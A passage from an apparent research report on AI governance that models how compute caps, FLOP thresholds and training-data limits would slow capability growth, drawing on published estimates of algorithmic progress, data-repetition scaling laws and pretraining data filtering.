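A 2026 estimate based on the AI Futures Model considers a more drastic policy, in which a company suddenly has to cut its R&D compute tenfold. A company that used half its compute for capability research would face roughly this cut if it had to reduce that share to 5%, as in one AI Futures Project proposal. The estimate is that the cut would slow takeoff about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, compared with freezing the company's compute at its old level. The slowdown would be larger compared with a company that keeps adding chips.

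The original AI Futures Model was not suited to this question. Like *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, it calculates effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by algorithmic efficiency. Both quantities build up over time. This is a reasonable shortcut while they grow smoothly, but a sudden cut changes the rate at which a company uses compute, not the amount it has already used.

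For example, suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute and planned to use another 100 this year, but a tenfold cut limits it to 10. A forecasting model can represent the cut by adding the 10 new units to the existing stock, making 110. Dividing the stock by ten instead would make capability fall overnight, as if the company had lost its best model. If algorithms also become three times as efficient, multiplying the whole stock by three gives 330 units of effective compute. But the first 100 units were used before the better algorithms existed. If only the 10 new units benefit from them, the total is 130.

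Dividing the stock therefore overstates the slowdown, while keeping it understates the slowdown. The 2026 estimate avoids both errors by treating training as a flow:

increase in E per year = T × A

E is effective compute, T is the training compute used per year, and A is algorithmic efficiency. A better algorithm raises the value of later training but not of training already done. This treats AI development as one continuous training run, but developers sometimes have to start from scratch. Doing so would take especially long after a cut in compute, so the slowdown might be larger than estimated.

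### The slowdown factor

Dividing both sides of that equation by E gives the growth rate of capability, g = T × A ÷ E. A tenfold cut in T reduces g tenfold at once. The growth rate then partly recovers, because algorithms keep improving while E barely grows. If compute stays at its new level, g rises until it matches the growth rate of A. The full equation is:

rate of change of g = g × (growth rate of T + growth rate of A − g)

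Algorithms improve at a growth rate of R ÷ A^b, the same kind of law as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. R is research effort, which now includes AI labour and research taste as well as experiment compute. The cut reduces research effort by a factor of r and slows overall progress by a factor of N.

Now compare a company that has suffered the cut with one that has not, when both reach the same capability E. Rearranging the first equation gives A = g × E ÷ T. The restricted company has one-tenth of the training compute and 1/N of the growth rate, so its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient as the other company's. It has already made the easier improvements, so its next ones are harder by a factor of (10/N)^b. Its progress is slower for this reason as well as because of its lower research effort:

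N = r × (10/N)^b

Solving for N gives:

N = (r × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

Two extreme cases provide a check. If ideas never get harder to find, b is 0 and N equals r, so only the loss of research effort matters. If b is extremely large, algorithms hardly improve whatever the company does. It then has to reach each level of capability with one-tenth of the training compute, and N approaches 10.

In a typical case where compute is the bottleneck, the AI Futures Model's default settings imply that a tenfold cut in compute divides research effort by 10^0.65, or about 4.5. If b is 0.5, then N = (4.5 × 3.16)^(2/3), or about 5.9, so a takeoff that would have taken one year would take almost six. The restricted company's algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's at the same capability.

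Full simulations with median settings gave values of N from 5.2 to about 6, depending on when the cut came. A cut two years before the Automated Coder caused about a fivefold slowdown, because human labour matters more at that point and compute less. The main sources of uncertainty are the current rate of algorithmic progress and the effect of compute on research effort, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers.

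A simpler model leads to a similar range. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses the same law for algorithms but has 8 settings instead of 33. Kwa puts b between 0.3 and 1. Under his ranges for the returns to compute, a tenfold cut would reduce research effort by a factor of about 3.3 to 7.6. With b at 0.5, the formula then gives a slowdown of between 4.8 and 8.3. His settings are also educated guesses, so the agreement shows that the formula is not very sensitive to them, but not that it is correct.

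### Restoring compute at once or in steps

The 2026 estimate covers only the cut, but the same equations can be used to calculate what happens when a limit ends. The calculation below is derived from the model, not taken from a published result. It uses the earlier example of a two-year freeze that leaves a 16x gap.

Without a limit, effective compute again grows twelvefold a year, including a threefold gain from algorithms. The calculation sets b at 0.5 and assumes that tenfold more compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for today's conditions. With these values, fourfold annual growth in compute produces the threefold gain from algorithms, so the assumptions are consistent. The calculation leaves out research by AI systems and any growth in human labour.

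By the end of the two-year freeze, algorithms are 4.4 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 9 times on the unrestricted path. Effective compute has reached 13 times its starting level instead of 144 times. Developers without a limit would have passed the 13-fold level after 13 months, so the freeze has delayed capability by only about 11 months.

If the government then lifts the limit all at once, the growth rate of effective compute jumps sixteenfold. The doubling time drops from about ten months to 19 days, compared with 102 days on the unrestricted path. The growth rate then falls by almost two-thirds within three months and continues to return towards normal. The table compares this with raising the limit smoothly by 16x or 8x a year until it meets the unrestricted path.

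| Path after year 2 | Fastest doubling time | Delay at year 3 | Delay at year 4 | Delay at year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit lifted at once | 19 days | 2.6 months | 1.3 months | 0.4 months |
| Limit raised 16x a year | 59 days | 13.1 months | 6.4 months | 1.4 months |
| Limit raised 8x a year | 71 days | 15.4 months | 13.7 months | 4.9 months |

A real schedule would probably raise the limit in steps. If the government doubled the limit every three months, the growth rate would double at each step and then fall back before the next. The shortest doubling time, about 42 days, would come at the final step. Growth would then still be less than half as fast as in the jump after lifting the limit all at once. Larger, less frequent steps would produce growth closer to that jump.

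Staged lifting also prolongs the delay, but most of it eventually disappears on every path. In this model, algorithmic efficiency depends on all the research effort so far. Research after the limit ends uses so much more compute that the two lost years soon make little difference. This result is close to the catch-up case in the AI Impacts analysis, and it supports the worry about overhang as long as chips keep accumulating.

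The result is very different if the stock of chips stays constant. Suppose a company works with one-tenth of its compute for two years and then gets the rest back. If the cut reduces research effort 2.5-fold, the company does 0.8 years' worth of research in that time. It has no growing supply of chips to make up the difference, so its algorithms stay about 1.2 years behind. The rate of progress still jumps when the compute returns, but most of the delay remains. A limit that also slows chip production therefore causes a more lasting delay and a smaller jump when it ends.

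The 19-day figure overstates how suddenly new systems would appear, since training a large model takes months and developers may need practice at each scale. Less capable AI systems would also contribute less research during the limit, which would make the delay last longer. But if their research made AI progress self-sustaining soon after the limit ended, growth might never slow back down.

### What would tell the models apart

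The two models predict broadly similar effects from a gradual slowdown in compute growth before AI does much of the research, because both assume that algorithmic progress depends heavily on experiment compute. Their predictions diverge as AI does more of the research. Slower compute growth always means slower progress under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, but in the AI Futures Model, better research by AI can offset part of the slowdown, and in some simulations it can sustain progress on its own.

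How much a compute limit would slow research depends on the relative importance of labour and compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that labour accounts for about 67% of research input at OpenAI, while Kwa's simpler model uses a share between 12% and 35%. If the higher figure is right and AI can replace human researchers, a compute limit would restrain research much less than the sixfold estimate suggests. Companies could measure r directly by giving similar research teams very different compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. Current estimates of r rest largely on researchers' guesses about how they would cope with less compute.

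A slowdown in compute growth would provide another test. It would favour the rule from Whitfill and colleagues if growth in time horizons slowed by nearly the same proportion, and the AI Futures Model if time horizons kept growing quickly while AI did more of the research. The recent acceleration in time horizons fits the AI Futures Model better, but it could also come from new training methods or from R&D compute that grew faster than public estimates suggest. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the latest measurements are close to that range.

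The clearest evidence would come from a company whose compute stayed fixed for at least a year. If its algorithmic progress slowed, new ideas would be getting harder to find faster than AI was improving at finding them. If progress held steady or sped up, a compute limit alone could not hold capability back for long.

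## How better algorithms loosen a fixed compute limit

A limit written in FLOP loosens as algorithms improve, even if the number stays the same. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the limit permits 27 times as much effective compute after three years, equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods in use when the ban began. If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, it permits 4,096 times as much, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs so far have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers would therefore stay below today's frontier for those three years at the slower rate, but could in theory far exceed it at the faster one.

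The freeze in the earlier calculation limited all of a developer's compute, including what it used for experiments, so algorithms improved more slowly. A cap on single training runs leaves developers free to run as many smaller experiments as they can afford, so efficiency might keep rising at close to its usual rate. Researchers disagree about what that rate is and how much of it depends on ever-larger training runs.

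### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

The usual figure of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In this version of the law, each parameter and each piece of training data counts for more in a later model:

effective parameters = N × e^(αt)

effective data = D × e^(βt)

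N is the number of parameters, D is the quantity of data, t is the time in years, and α and β are the rates of improvement. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3).

A recalculation with newer data widened that interval to between 1.5x and 64x, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Anson Ho, who wrote that article and led the 2024 study, acknowledges a serious objection to the study. Its fitted formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the forecast linking time horizons to compute growth, has argued that because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

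Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

C = k × log(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, much as Whitfill and colleagues did with their two model families, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

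That figure depends heavily on k. LLaMA 2 alone implies 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20x, and with statistical error the range runs from 1x to 50x. By a more direct estimate from the same data, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. A cap on training runs would therefore slow progress by a little less than half, provided that algorithms kept improving as before. The fixed-compute gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a cap might nearly halt progress or barely slow it.

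*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives much higher figures. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the first author of the proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by capability, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a mean weighted by his own judgement of each level's reliability.

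The individual lines range from about 2x a year at one capability level to 30,000x at another. A critic in the comments blamed inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute to reach a new level and so made its successors look like algorithmic breakthroughs. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the mean was 44x and the median was still 16x. His overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. The critic forecast a fall of about 13x over the next year at one capability level. He thought benchmark scores would overstate the real gain, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on them, but he agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress.

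Other evidence is closer to the older figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell about 3.2x a year after correcting for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's own best guess, published by Epoch AI, is about 10x once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the long first phase of training on general data. Almost none of the estimates capture it properly because companies rarely disclose how much compute it uses.

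### Matching an old result and reaching a new one

The researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it.

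Later developers can catch up much faster because they can learn from the first model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used about 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. But distillation cannot give developers the capabilities of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if nobody has trained one.

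The effect of a limit therefore depends on whether developers have already trained models above it. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could use older models, trained with over a hundred times that much compute, as teachers for new ones. Capability under the cap might then rise at roughly the catch-up rate until it approached that of the older models. After that, it would rise at the slower frontier rate, which would apply from the start if the cap were set at the current frontier. A rule against distilling from older models would help, but it would be hard to stop developers from using openly released ones.

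*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. Advances shared across the industry made compute only about 7.5 times as effective over the same period. The compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a larger factor, 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

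On these figures, a cap at the frontier would restrain capability far more than the fall in compute needed to match old results suggests. But the last frontier model in the analysis is GPT-4.5, which lacks the reasoning training that has driven much of the progress since. Ho and colleagues included reasoning models, which account for every advance in their frontier after October 2024. They attribute about half of recent progress to better algorithms and data. Despite its wide range, their estimate is the better guide to a limit imposed now.

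### How much compute new algorithms need

If developers need large amounts of compute to invent better algorithms, a compute limit might also slow the algorithmic progress that loosens it. Barnett, also at MIRI, tested this in a 2025 study that catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP used to train every model reported in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

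Many important ideas needed very little compute. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is 25,000 times that. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. But one of the nine, ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

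Barnett then found that a cap at the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half. Scher and colleagues would allow twice that many chips outside monitored sites. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Compute caps might have more effect in future. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5x a year and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1x. Both rose faster than falling prices can explain. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. But some of the growth may only reflect the compute researchers had available, and they might have managed with less.

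The catalogue has survivorship bias. It covers published experiments behind ideas that worked, and leaves out failed ideas, unreported preliminary tests and much of the later work needed to check that a method still helped in larger models. Researchers under a cap would have to spend compute on the failures too, since they could not know in advance which ideas would succeed. Denain and Wu found that experiments and other work outside the final training run take up most R&D compute, so the omitted compute could be large. The catalogue also excludes post-training methods and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

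Barnett expects, however, that researchers under a cap would economise by running smaller experiments, abandoning unpromising ones sooner and looking for ideas that need less compute. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued instead that most past innovations would not have happened if computing had never become cheaper, because they came from trial and error that would have been too expensive. The commenter thought shortages would have pushed researchers towards hand-made tweaks of no lasting value. Barnett's figures show that a researcher can demonstrate a good idea with little compute, but they don't measure how much compute a whole field needs to find one.

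### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow, and a catalogue of initial experiments cannot show this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by testing its components. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the tested gains came to less than tenfold in total.

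They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 models gave a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. A better balance between parameters and data added another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the better balance together accounted for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

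Historical estimates of algorithmic progress come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Part of the measured efficiency gain came from applying a few old inventions at ever-larger scale, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing. New inventions would still loosen a fixed compute limit, but probably more slowly than past rates imply. For small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about a 20-fold efficiency gain over a decade, or roughly 35% a year.

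*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this effect, in which better algorithms raise capability only while developers have enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually levels off however good the algorithms become. The paper adds that a lasting limit might redirect research towards methods suited to small training runs, as already happens in academic laboratories. That shift could partly restore the lost progress.

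A limit could also prevent developers from recognising good ideas, because a method that performs poorly in small models might work very well in large ones. The reverse is common. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. After a long limit, developers would therefore have a stock of methods they had never tried above it, some of which would fail at larger scales. The algorithmic part of the overhang would be smaller than it appeared, and developers would need time to find out which methods worked.

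The evidence for scale-dependence is still thin. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less for LSTMs, so the results for 2023 models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that capability rose over the year before its 2026 analysis without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) attributes most of the measured gains to better data. Patel and Han (2026) reached a similar result in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which compared improvements in models and datasets between 2019 and 2025, but they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. The more that progress comes from cleaner or better-chosen data, the less a limit on training runs would do to stop it.

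### Capability from outside the main training run

Developers can also improve a model substantially without a larger pre-training run. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the size of the pre-training run was a reasonable guide to a model's capability. Reasoning training weakened the connection between the two. It rewards a model for solving problems correctly and teaches it to work through them at length before answering.

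An article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77% and 95%. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, but Epoch AI thinks it probably did. Epoch AI also thinks the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Spending that compute on more pre-training instead would have barely changed the scores.

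On the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1-high 2.28, a gain equal to almost a year of progress at the frontier. With the average value of k, a developer would have needed about 20 times as much pre-training compute for the same gain. The values from the separate LLaMA families give a range of 13 to 70 times. Even a limit that counted reasoning training would have done little to prevent the jump, because a developer already at the limit could have made room for that training by cutting pre-training by a tenth, losing only about 0.02 units of capability.

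DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. These early gains took unusually little compute, and developers have since used far more on the method. Epoch AI reported that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, fast enough to soon rival pre-training. A limit on total training compute would restrict reasoning training more as its compute use grew, but a limit on pre-training alone would not restrict it at all.

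Part of o1's advantage comes from using more compute on each answer. A cap on training does not cover this inference compute or the software that lets a model search the web, run code or use other tools, and both can raise capability after training has ended. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that governments might have to monitor inference if longer reasoning made permitted models dangerous. If dangerous uses required a lot of inference, they might be possible only at large sites that governments already monitored.

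Scher doubts that cost would be much of a barrier. He cites research in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that what matters is whether a model can do the task at all. His critic replies that inference costs still matter for the hardest tasks current models can do. A cap on chips would limit inference as well as training, but one strict enough to prevent long reasoning would also restrict ordinary use.

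### What it would take to hold capability constant

To keep a training limit equally strict, a regulator would have to divide it each year by the growth in efficiency. The table shows what a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to become after three years. The last column shows how long 16 H100s running at full speed would take to reach the new limit. Scher and colleagues would allow at most that many outside monitored sites. Real training runs would take longer because they use only part of a chip's full speed.

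| Growth in efficiency per year | Limit needed after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 months |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days |
| 10x | 10²¹ FLOP | 17 hours |
| 16x | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 hours |
| 50x | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 8 minutes |

Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth runs from the first row to the last. In the last row, the limit would be lower than the compute used to develop the transformer. If a regulator assumed 3x a year and the true rate was 10x, developers would have 37 times as much effective compute as intended after three years. If the regulator assumed 10x and the true rate was 3x, the limit would by then be 37 times too strict and would prohibit a lot of harmless work.

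At the higher rates, lowering the training limit would not be enough, because small unmonitored groups of chips could reach it within hours. The regulator would also have to lower the hardware limit, and would then have many more sites to find and inspect. Barnett argues that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. He proposes focusing these restrictions on work that raises general capability. Verifying them would be difficult, however, and tracking human researchers would achieve much less once AI could do the research.

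A falling limit also does not affect models that already exist. Developers can copy them easily, and Barnett doubts that any government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The regulator might stop new models from exceeding the old ones, but could not reduce capability below the level already reached. It would also have to account for reasoning training, tools and inference, whose effects vary too much for a single yearly adjustment. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks periodic updates to a compute threshold are probably insufficient, and suggests combining compute measurements with tests of what models can do.

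A regulator could use such tests to learn when its assumed rate was wrong. In simulations with moderately noisy data, Ho and colleagues' capability scale detected a doubling in the speed of progress across all models within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. A regulator that tightened the limit after every alarm would often do so without cause, but waiting for confirmation would give developers more time to train models the regulator had meant to prevent.

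## What happens when training data is limited

A developer short of data has more ways to compensate than one short of compute. It can train on the same text several times, build a larger model, or use existing models to write new text. It can also move compute to reinforcement learning, the method used to train models to reason, which needs problems with checkable answers rather than more text. All these substitutes use compute, so the effect of a data limit depends on how much compute developers have.

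*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training, according to which resource limits the result. Scaling research has mostly assumed that compute is the scarce resource, but that assumption is weakening. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year.

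### Training on the same text again

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the standard scaling law for predicting loss assumes every training token is new. A developer with limited data that relied on this law would expect too much from a large training run.

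Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to see how much value text keeps when a model reads it again. One model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size made a single pass over 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. The researchers fitted this formula to their results:

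effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* measures how slowly repeated text loses its value. With R* estimated at about 15, four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times, no matter how many passes. The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because some models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through.

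Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the loss of value more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after roughly this many passes:

2.7 × (D ÷ N)^0.24

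D is the total number of tokens processed, counting repeats, and N is the number of parameters. The formula gives five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio when developers want to use compute efficiently, and about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

When the amount of text was fixed, adding compute eventually made models worse. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the text. Beyond that point, either a larger model or more passes raised the loss. This is overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Larger models also did best with fewer passes. With a billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

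These results give a rough idea of how soon a freeze on data would start to hurt. Efficient training divides extra compute about equally between parameters and data, so a fourfold rise in compute requires twice as much text. A developer that starts with one pass over its text and whose compute grows 4x a year would need four passes after two years and 16 after four. Based on the 2023 results, repetition would work almost as well as new text for the first two years, but further repetition would lose most of its benefit after four. Based on Chai and Xiong's results, the model's loss would stop improving after about two and a half years. A freeze on training compute, by contrast, would immediately stop training runs from growing.

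### Using more compute on a fixed stock of text

Kim and colleagues looked for the best model that developers could train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Models trained with the usual methods soon overfitted. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers chose the best number of passes over the data for each.

Stronger weight decay solved much of the problem. This setting pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which discourages it from memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The best model trained in the usual way had a loss of 3.75.

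Averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, worked better still. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the usual method would have achieved with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. A single small model can keep most of the gain from an ensemble. One with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models that size when it trained partly on text the ensemble had generated.

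A model could even improve on a teacher of its own size. The teacher had a loss of 3.71, and a new model trained on a mixture of real text and the teacher's output reached 3.44. A model trained on the output alone reached only 4.07, so synthetic text supplemented real text but did not replace it. The teacher was trained on only the same 200 million tokens, whereas developers under a real data limit could use output from models trained on far more.

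A data limit therefore loosens as methods improve, much as a compute limit does. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so developers who adapted their methods could probably keep improving for longer than two and a half years. How much longer is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues' advantage held in tests on up to 1.6 billion tokens, but leading developers train on trillions. Their most striking result, that an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a model trained on 73 billion, was also partly due to better settings. Smaller batches alone accounted for a good part of the gain over the default training on 4 billion tokens.

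### What doubling the permitted data would gain

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained five sizes of model on four amounts of text and fitted a law to the 20 results. For an extremely large model with well-chosen settings and no limit on compute, it gives:

lowest achievable loss = 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125)

Doubling U, the number of unique tokens in billions, multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.125), or 0.917, which removes about 8% of the loss that more data could remove. Halving that part of the loss would take about 256 times as much text. If a government raised a data limit from 200 million to 400 million tokens, the lowest achievable loss would fall from about 3.055 to 2.827. The law that Kim and colleagues fitted for single models gives almost the same fall, about 0.23.

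The gain is smaller for smaller models. Under the full law, which includes model size, the same doubling lowers the loss by 0.11 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.21 for one with 1.4 billion. The jump after a data limit ends would therefore be larger if developers' compute had kept growing during the limit.

None of this gives a reliable forecast for the largest models, because Xu and colleagues tested no more than 400 million tokens. If the data grew from 10 trillion to 20 trillion tokens, loss would fall by about 0.06 under their law, but by less than 0.01 under an older formula that they fitted to the same results and found less accurate.

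Loss also doesn't track all capabilities equally well. When Xu and colleagues improved their training method, the loss of their largest model fell by about 0.03. Its score on one reading test rose by ten percentage points, from below chance to slightly above it, while its scores on several other tests barely changed.

### Withholding hazardous material

A government or company is more likely to restrict a particular kind of text than the total amount. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers a version of this case where one part of the training mixture is plentiful and others are scarce. Withholding a small part of the mixture would barely affect a model's general ability, but the model might lack specific knowledge.

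In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could be misused. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without the documents a filter had flagged. The filter removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of training, including a good deal of harmless material. A more selective version, which used a second model to check the flagged documents, needed less than 1% as much compute as training.

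Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the withheld subject. They scored no better than chance on one form of the test, but on ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering was somewhat less effective than the best safeguards added after training. The models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

The effect was also durable. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added after training, but it did not restore knowledge that a model had never learned. When the researchers trained the models on about 300 million tokens of material on the withheld subject, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the other safeguards. But when the researchers supplied a relevant passage with each question,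 the filtered models could use it straight away, and no safeguard withstood the training and the supplied passages together.

The first result does not show what would happen if a developer restored all the filtered-out data. The extra training data amounted to less than 0.1% of the original, far less than the filter had removed. The tests also measured factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability, and a larger model might infer more of the information missing from its training data.

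### Publishers' restrictions

Publishers restrict data for commercial reasons. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit, and some publishers forbid AI training in their terms of use or put their articles behind a paywall. These limits are only partly effective, because a crawler can ignore robots.txt and public collections of web text still contain pages that their owners have since closed to crawlers.

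Publishers have loosened data limits by selling licences. The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December but agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon. Each agreement opens one body of text to one developer, so the overall limit rises in small steps. These steps depend on price and bargaining power, whereas steps in a staged safety plan would depend on whether anyone has shown that the resulting models are safe.

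A single licence probably adds little to general capability. If it gave a developer 1% more unique text, the law from Xu and colleagues implies that the reducible part of the loss would fall by only about 0.12%. This estimate assumes all text is equally useful, but publishers mostly sell text that is more accurate or more recent than the average web page.

### Why data is hard to take back

A government that regrets raising a compute limit can lower it again. Models trained in the meantime would remain, but developers would still need many chips for every new run, and inspectors can find and count chips. Released text is harder to take back because it costs almost nothing to copy, fits on a few disks, and stays just as useful however many developers use it. Releasing text also takes effect sooner than raising a compute limit, because developers with spare compute could begin training on it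 immediately, without waiting for a data centre or chip factory to be built.

Deleting the text would not remove what models had learned from it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo earlier attempts to permanently suppress a model's knowledge. The text that models write can also pass on what they have learned, as it did with Kim and colleagues' ensembles. When Anthropic settled a lawsuit with authors in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but it did not have to withdraw any models. A government that reimposed a rule such as the proposed ban on training with customer data could not recover the conversations that developers had already used.

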